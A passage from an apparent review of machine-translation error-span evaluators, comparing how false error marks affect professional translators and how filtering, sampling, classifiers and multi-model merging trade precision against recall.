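When an editor sees the marks, a false positive can waste time or prompt a change to correct text. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested both with 42 professional translators. An open translation model, NLLB 3.3B, translated 64 English documents into Italian and Dutch. Half of the material was of a kind that translators find slow, biomedical abstracts, and the rest was social media posts. Twelve translators per language then corrected the output in four groups of three:

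- one group saw no highlights;
- one saw the errors that xCOMET marked;
- one saw the words about which the translation model itself was uncertain;
- one saw the words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, as a best case.

Sarti and colleagues tested whether highlights cause edits by checking how often translators without highlights changed the same stretches of text. The table gives shares of characters.

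| Highlights | Italian: all text edited | Italian: highlighted text edited | Italian: same text edited without highlights | Dutch: all text edited | Dutch: highlighted text edited | Dutch: same text edited without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | – | – | 14% | – | – |
| xCOMET | 16% | 28% | 14% | 9% | 24% | 28% |
| Model's uncertainty | 13% | 25% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
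| Other professionals' edits | 12% | 37% | 18% | 10% | 26% | 28% |

Italian translators changed the highlighted text about twice as often when they could see the highlights, while Dutch translators changed it slightly less often. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may partly explain the difference.

In the Italian text, translators who saw xCOMET's highlights changed about 16 of every 100 characters, while those who didn't changed 5. xCOMET highlighted 12% of the text, but only 3 or 4 of the 16 changed characters were highlighted. Most of the additional edits were therefore in text xCOMET had not highlighted, so translators were not simply obeying false highlights. The highlights may have made them more suspicious of the whole translation, or the three translators in that group may just edit more than the others, which is hard to rule out with groups this small.

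Editors left most of the highlighted text unchanged, even in the best case. Counting by character exaggerates the number of false positives, though. If a translator changes *traduttore* to the feminine *traduttrice*, only the ending changes, so most of a correct highlight counts as unedited. For the same reason, Sarti and colleagues think recall is a better measure of highlight quality than precision. A highlight can be useful to an editor even if it is too long.

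It is less clear whether the extra edits were needless. Independent professionals scored the edited translations, and in most cases quality rose close to the maximum with or without highlights, which suggests that many of the additional Italian edits made little difference. But Sarti and colleagues had also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than translators without highlights.

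No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted, so over-prediction would add editing time. With highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and the same share were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. A translator has to research a suspicious medical term but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

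The translators were unenthusiastic about the highlights. Some called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others ignored them because they had noticed errors that were not highlighted and decided to check every sentence anyway. Translators who saw highlights based on other professionals' edits were hardly more positive, and only one of them found that the highlights made editing faster and easier. Removing false positives may therefore not be enough to make highlights useful.

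### Automatic correction and training

Programs that correct translations can also act on false error marks. If an evaluator wrongly marks the phrase "is sleeping" as an error, a language model asked to repair it may replace it with another correct phrase or with something worse. There is little direct evidence of this effect. Lavie and colleagues report that systems in WMT's 2025 correction contest struggled to keep their edits minimal even when they had information about the translation's quality. That result doesn't separate the effect of false marks from the models' own tendency to rewrite.

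Developers also use evaluators to filter training data, choose among candidate translations and reward a translation model during training. When the candidates translate the same sentence, false positives caused by the source still partly cancel because they affect every candidate, but those caused by style don't. A system that always picks the candidate with the fewest marked errors, or is trained towards that goal, would drift towards phrasing the evaluator doesn't mark, even if people like the alternatives just as much.

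## Ways to raise precision and what they cost in recall

An evaluator that reports only the errors it is surest of will usually gain precision, but it will also miss more real errors. Whether a filter is worth using depends on how well it tells correct marks from false ones. Suppose it keeps a share t of the evaluator's correct marks and a share f of the false ones. Then:

recall after = t × recall before

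correct marks per false mark after = (t / f) × correct marks per false mark before

A filter that deletes marks at random keeps, on average, the same share of correct marks (t) as of false ones (f), so it lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged. If 40 of 100 marks are correct and a filter keeps 36 of those and 30 of the 60 false ones, precision rises from 40% to 55% and recall falls by a tenth. Papers on these methods rarely report t and f, but readers can sometimes estimate them from the published figures.

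### Discarding uncertain marks

xCOMET attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each span, and users can discard every span below a chosen threshold. Lyu and colleagues tried this on WMT's 2024 MQM data, where xCOMET without a threshold marked about 104,000 spans and the annotators marked 24,500. The table shows the version that reads a reference translation. System ranking is soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well the evaluator reproduces the human ranking of translation systems.

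| Confidence threshold | Character F-score | System ranking | Segment ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 30.2 | 75.7 | 55.3 |
| 0.5 | 35.2 | 75.3 | 55.2 |
| 0.7 | 48.2 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
| 0.9 | 55.8 | 70.3 | 52.6 |
| 1.0 | 56.0 | 65.7 | 51.8 |

The F-score nearly doubles while the rankings get worse. Part of the rise probably comes from averaging the F-score over segments, because an error-free segment gets a full score when no errors are marked in it. The reference-free version of xCOMET reaches almost the same F-score, 56.3, at a threshold of 1.0, which would be expected if both were leaving most segments unmarked. The worse rankings suggest that the threshold also removes error spans that carried information about quality.

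A moderate threshold doesn't always make rankings worse. Without a reference, a threshold of 0.5 raised the F-score from 28.9 to 32.1 and improved both rankings very slightly. A threshold of 0.7 raised the system-ranking score from 68.8 to 72.0 but slightly lowered the segment-ranking score. With a reference, every threshold that raised the F-score made the system ranking worse.

### Correcting each error to test it

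MQM-APE, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests each mark by trying to repair it. In the sentence "The old dog is sleeping in the kitchen today", only "kitchen" is wrong. If the evaluator marks "kitchen" and "is sleeping", the method works as follows:

1. The model writes one corrected translation for each mark, for example with "garden" for "kitchen" and with "sleeps" for "is sleeping".
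2. The model compares each corrected translation with the original and picks the better one. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because models can favour whichever option comes first.
3. The program keeps a mark if the correction won. Here it should keep "kitchen" and drop "is sleeping".

The same model performs all three tasks. The table gives results for five of the eight models on WMT's 2022 data, before and after filtering. The last two columns are estimates. The share of correct words kept is the share of errors kept, multiplied by the new precision and divided by the old one. This assumes the deleted spans were as long as the others.

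| Model | Errors per segment | Span precision | System accuracy | Correct words kept | False words kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8b | 1.49 → 0.75 | 9.0 → 10.4 | 77.4 → 83.2 | 58% | 50% |
| Llama3-70b | 1.02 → 0.75 | 16.2 → 17.2 | 82.5 → 85.0 | 78% | 73% |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 2.20 → 1.68 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 87.2 → 88.3 | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 1.30 → 0.91 | 9.2 → 10.3 | 84.7 → 85.8 | 78% | 69% |
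| Tower-13b | 1.75 → 0.88 | 21.2 → 21.4 | 83.6 → 85.0 | 51% | 50% |

The filter does little better than random removal when measured against the human spans. It removes half of the words that Llama3-8b marks wrongly and about 42% of those it marks correctly. Llama3-8b then has nearly as many errors per segment as the annotators, who marked 0.67, but nine in ten of the words it marks are still outside the gold spans. Lu and colleagues left out recall because the method only selects from errors the evaluator has already reported. Recall can therefore only fall, and a user would want to know by how much.

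Across the eight models combined, the filter was no more likely to discard minor errors than major ones, keeping 62% of each. Most of the discarded errors were minor because most of the original ones were. Without Tower-7b, which lost more than half of its marked errors, the filter kept 70% of the major errors and 63% of the minor ones.

Yet system accuracy rose for seven of the eight models and stayed the same for the eighth. Having fewer marks can't fully explain this, because deleting errors at random made the evaluators worse at comparing translations of the same segment. Perhaps the filter keeps many real errors that the annotators missed. Those would improve the scores but still count as false words in the table.

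A model's approval of its own correction also may not show that the marked words were wrong, because the correction can be better for other reasons. The instruction requires the model to address the marked error but doesn't forbid other changes, so while replacing "is sleeping" it may also change "kitchen" to "garden". If the new sentence is judged better because of that second change, the false mark is kept. Lu and colleagues suspect that Tower-13b does something similar by repairing several major errors at once. A model can also discard a correct mark when it spots a mistranslation but can't find the right word.

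The comparison step can also be wrong. When Llama3-8b rated its own correction better, CometKiwi, a trained metric that needs no reference, agreed 64% of the time. Across the eight models, agreement ranged from 57% to 80%. Overall results were similar when CometKiwi made the comparisons, so the method doesn't depend on a model judging its own work. A stronger editor and an independent judge might separate true from false marks better, but these results are for open models from 2024 or earlier. Popov and colleagues left MQM-APE out of their 2026 comparison because of its multi-stage workflow.

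Filtering also more than triples the text that the models generate, from about 47 tokens per segment to 156.

### Checking first whether anything is wrong

Another approach is to decide first whether a translation needs marking at all, since a false mark in a perfect translation is especially wasteful. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to do this before a Qwen3 model looks for errors. If the classifier labels the translation correct, the system returns no spans.

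| WMT 2023 test data | Chinese–English | English–German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean translations | 1,109 | 1,131 |
| Clean translations that the classifier let through | 350 (32%) | 507 (45%) |
| Faulty translations | 555 | 756 |
| Faulty translations that the classifier let through | 36 (6.5%) | 38 (5.0%) |

The classifier prevents false marks in a third to almost half of the clean translations but misses the errors in about one in 17 faulty translations. With the 4B model and a short list of error types, adding the classifier raised word precision in Chinese–English from 13.7 to 15.9 and lowered recall from 68.5 to 63.9. It removed 21% of the falsely marked words and 7% of the correctly marked ones, a far better ratio than MQM-APE's.

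The rest of the system controls how many error types the prompt describes. A second classifier picks up to three broad MQM categories, such as accuracy or style, and the prompt lists a few specific errors from each. If the first attempt looks insufficient, the system tries again with a longer list.

One Chinese–English example shows why list length matters. The translation has "the Midwest" where the source refers to China and the West, and it says that the author, rather than the reader, hopes to see the original. Annotators had marked nine words. The precision and recall that Xu and colleagues report imply these counts:

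| Error types in the prompt | Words marked | Of these, in gold spans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Short list | 2 | 2 |
| Medium list | 8 | 7 |
| Full list | 29 | 9 |

With the full list, the model found every annotated word by marking most of the sentence.

The next table gives Qwen3-8B results for the whole Chinese–English test set. "Amount marked" is again recall divided by precision, here counted in words.

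| Setting | Precision | Recall | Amount marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No list of error types | 18.2 | 53.6 | 2.9 |
| Short list | 14.8 | 65.6 | 4.4 |
| Medium list | 15.4 | 66.0 | 4.3 |
| Full list | 10.9 | 76.5 | 7.0 |
| Full list, with the classifier for correct translations | 13.7 | 70.5 | 5.1 |
| Complete system | 22.3 | 69.8 | 3.1 |

Xu and colleagues describe the fifth row as the classifier combined with the short list. But recall would then have risen from 65.6 to 70.5, which is impossible if the classifier only removes marks. The numbers fit the classifier combined with the full list, where recall falls by 8%, close to the share of faulty translations that the classifier lets through.

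The complete system has higher precision and recall than the plain prompt, so this remedy doesn't have to lower recall. But it still marks three times as many words as the annotators did. It also learned from annotations made for the same WMT contest, so some of the gain may come from learning those annotators' habits. When Qwen3-8B chose the error types itself, without a trained classifier, precision rose only to 21.0 and recall fell to 51.6. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well the system works under other annotation standards.

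### Choosing the most typical annotation

The methods described so far take the evaluator's list of errors as given. In December 2025, Lyu and colleagues instead changed how the model chooses its list. A language model assigns a probability to every possible list, and the usual approach is to search for the most probable one. This search can return a bad list even when sensible lists hold most of the probability.

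Suppose a model produces ten lists for the sentence with "kitchen". Three are identical and mark only "is sleeping". The other seven all mark "kitchen", but no two are the same, because they differ in where the span begins or in the severity assigned to the error. The most common list is then wrong, although seven of the ten include the real error.

Sometimes the probabilities are misleading. In one example, the German translation of "I've wanted to fly since I was a child" used *da* ("because") instead of *seit* ("since"). Llama 3.3 assigned the human annotation a log-likelihood of −10.84 and an incorrect one −2.86, which made the incorrect annotation about 2,900 times as probable.

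Minimum Bayes risk decoding looks for the most typical list instead. The model samples up to 256 lists, a program compares each with all the others, and the one with the highest average similarity becomes the answer. The result depends on how the program measures similarity, and Lyu and colleagues tried three ways:

- the difference between the two MQM scores, which ignores where the errors are;
- the ordinary character F-score;
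- SoftF1, their repaired F-score, which compares severity character by character and doesn't drop to zero when one list is empty.

The table shows how many spans each choice produced on the 2024 MQM data with Llama 3.3 70B and 256 samples. "Most probable", included for comparison, means the most probable of the sampled lists.

| Annotation | Major | Minor | Total | Major errors per minor error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
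| Human annotators | 9,000 | 15,500 | 24,500 | 0.58 |
| Most probable | 18,900 | 18,700 | 37,600 | 1.01 |
| Most typical, by score | 13,000 | 59,600 | 72,600 | 0.21 |
| Most typical, by F-score | 20,500 | 25,900 | 46,400 | 0.79 |
| Most typical, by SoftF1 | 13,100 | 20,100 | 33,200 | 0.65 |

SoftF1 cuts the number of predicted errors from 53% above the human count to 36% above it. Major errors fall by 31%, while minor errors rise slightly. Because major errors weigh five times as much as minor ones, the total penalty falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the human penalty, ignoring the floor on scores.

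The other two measures make over-prediction worse. Any list that marks something has an ordinary F-score of zero when compared with an empty list, however much it marks, which probably explains why that measure raised the total. Comparing scores produced three times the human count, perhaps because the researchers sampled at a high temperature to get varied lists, and a typical list then contains many stray minor errors.

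It is less clear whether the remaining spans are better. Lyu and colleagues used SoftF1 both to choose the lists and as their main measure of success, and they warn that this favours their method. The ordinary F-score, a somewhat more independent check, rose for three of the four models, most of all for Mistral Large (42.7 to 49.4), but fell for Llama (53.1 to 51.3). Llama's system ranking still improved, from 82.3 to 84.8. The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately, so we can't rule out that some of the major errors that disappeared were real.

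Sampling 256 lists for every translation takes a lot of computation, and Llama gained little with only 16. So Lyu and colleagues trained Llama to prefer the most typical list over the least typical one, using about 110,000 translations and no human annotations. The trained model generates only one list per translation and slightly outperformed the full sampling procedure. Its ordinary F-score was 53.8, up from 47.5 for a single list from the untrained model, and its system-ranking score rose from 82.0 to 85.7. The trained version looks more practical for anyone who can train the model.

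### Training on human annotations

A model that over-predicts could also learn from human examples how much to mark. In the most direct attempt, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Google's team fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on those from 2024.

Fine-tuning brought a modest benefit. When given a reference translation, the fine-tuned model averaged a character F-score of 20.3 over three language pairs, compared with 20.5 for xCOMET. In Japanese–Chinese, it scored 25.3, while Gemma 3 without fine-tuning scored 28.4. The team attributes this to the difficulty of the task and to differences in annotators' habits between years and languages. Even a version trained on the Japanese–Chinese test annotations scored only 37.1 on them.

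The team reports only F-scores, so its results don't show whether training raised precision. In the 2025 contest, the model over-predicted far more against ESA annotations than against MQM ones, which suggests that it learned the habits of one group of annotators. Fine-tuning on the sparser ESA annotations would presumably reduce the over-prediction, but the model would then learn to overlook the errors those annotators missed.

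### Side-by-side judging, second passes and merged reports

Popov and colleagues tested several ways of getting a second opinion on their English–Russian data. When Gemini 3 Flash saw two translations of the same source in one call, its precision rose because it dropped 30% of its false marks but only 16% of its correct ones. Its recall on severe errors fell from 62.2 to 56.4. Claude Opus 4.6's precision also rose, from 46.9 to 50.5. Side-by-side judging costs no more than separate calls, and was slightly cheaper with GPT-5.4.

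The next table shows methods that use several calls. The merged reports come from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the last row adds Grok-4 and Kimi K2.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Recall on severe errors | Spans per gold span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call to GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 1.1 |
| Second pass may only add spans | 40.5 | 58.4 | 80.3 | 1.4 |
| Second pass may add and edit spans | 46.3 | 52.2 | 76.5 | 1.1 |
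| Separate calls for meaning and language, lists joined | 37.6 | 54.8 | 76.9 | 1.5 |
| Separate calls for meaning and language, lists merged by a model | 51.1 | 41.0 | 64.1 | 0.8 |
| Three models, merged by Claude | 45.8 | 60.3 | 82.0 | 1.3 |
| Three models, merged by Gemini | 49.7 | 51.7 | 74.1 | 1.0 |
| Five models, merged by Claude | 42.1 | 62.6 | 84.3 | 1.5 |

Asking a model to review its own list of error spans did not improve precision. When the second pass could only add spans, it added about 33 for every 100 gold spans, and only about seven of the 33 matched. When it could also edit the list, the result was close to that of a single call.

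Merging is more useful, but mainly for recall. ORBIT-MC, which uses Claude to merge the output of three models, finds far more gold errors than any of the three alone, with slightly lower precision than each of them. For severe errors, it improves both recall and precision, with a precision of 70.6 compared with 63.5 to 68.3 for the separate models. Part of the overall gain comes from running a model more than once, since merging three runs of the same model raised the F-score from 48.7 to 50.8, compared with 52.1 for merging three different models.

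Precision depends heavily on which model merges the reports. Given the same three reports, Gemini keeps fewer spans than Claude and is more precise. Gemini's merged report is 3.5 points more precise than the report from a single GPT-5.4 call, with no loss of recall. Popov and colleagues put the cost of ORBIT-MC at about $1,720 for 10,000 segments, compared with $85 for one GPT-5.4 call per segment.

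Merging can lower both precision and F-score where the gold annotation is sparse. On WMT's English–Chinese ESA data, precision fell from 10.7 with the single call to 9.2 with ORBIT-MC, and F-score fell from 18.3 to 16.1.

### Agreement between models as a filter

A stricter rule would keep a span only if two models mark it. This works well if their false marks are independent. If each model wrongly marks 5% of correct words, both would then mark only 0.25% of them. But models trained on similar text may wrongly mark the same unusual phrase, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence of an error. Popov and colleagues didn't test such a vote because models often mark the same error with different boundaries, categories and severities, and a program would need rules to reconcile them.

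Requiring agreement also lowers recall sharply. In Popov and colleagues' data, professional linguists match only about 45% of each other's marks, so keeping only those shared with one colleague would remove more than half of an expert's marks. Some of the removed marks would be matters of taste, but others would be real errors that only one person noticed.

The contest system in *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* uses agreement more cautiously, to decide which spans to add. It keeps GPT-5.5's spans whether or not another model marks them. It adds a span that Gemini 3.6 Flash marks elsewhere in the sentence only if a small trained tagger has marked an overlapping span. Together with wider spans and a fallback for sentences with no marked spans, this raised the contest score from 0.4786 to 0.4967. The three changes were introduced together, so the gain doesn't show how well agreement separates true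 from false spans.

This kind of system still marked many false errors. In cross-validation of an earlier variant, 51.7% of the predicted spans matched no gold span, and 33.7% of the gold spans matched no predicted span.

### When to favour precision and when recall

The right balance depends on what a false mark costs compared with a missed error. If p is the probability that a span is a real error, marking it pays off when

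p × cost of missing the error > (1 − p) × cost of a false mark

About 21% of the spans that GPT-5.4 added in its second pass matched a gold error, so showing them is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 3.8 times as harmful as showing a false mark. That is easily true for a medical leaflet, where a false mark takes up a minute of a translator's time and a wrong dose could injure someone, but it may not be true for a social media post.

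Automatic correction needs high precision, because a false mark can lead the program to damage a correct sentence. If the damage is about as bad as leaving an error in place, the program should change only spans that are more likely wrong than right. For most of the evaluators here, fewer than half of the marked spans are errors, at least when judged against human annotations, so it makes sense to restrict automatic changes to errors the model rates as severe.

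A company that publishes translations unchecked when the evaluator flags no errors in them should favour recall. The classifier in *Rubric-as-Experts* did not flag 386 Chinese–English translations, and 36 of them (9%) contained an annotated error. That rate might be acceptable for product reviews but not for contracts. Precision determines how much checking the company saves, so it should decide how many missed errors it can tolerate and choose the most precise evaluator within that limit.

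Neither precision nor recall is a good guide to how well an evaluator compares translation systems. When xCOMET had a reference translation, raising its threshold improved its F-score but worsened its ranking of systems. Side-by-side judging made Gemini 3 Flash miss more errors but raised the share of translation pairs it ranked correctly from 68.0% to 73.3%. Developers who need a ranking should test its accuracy directly.
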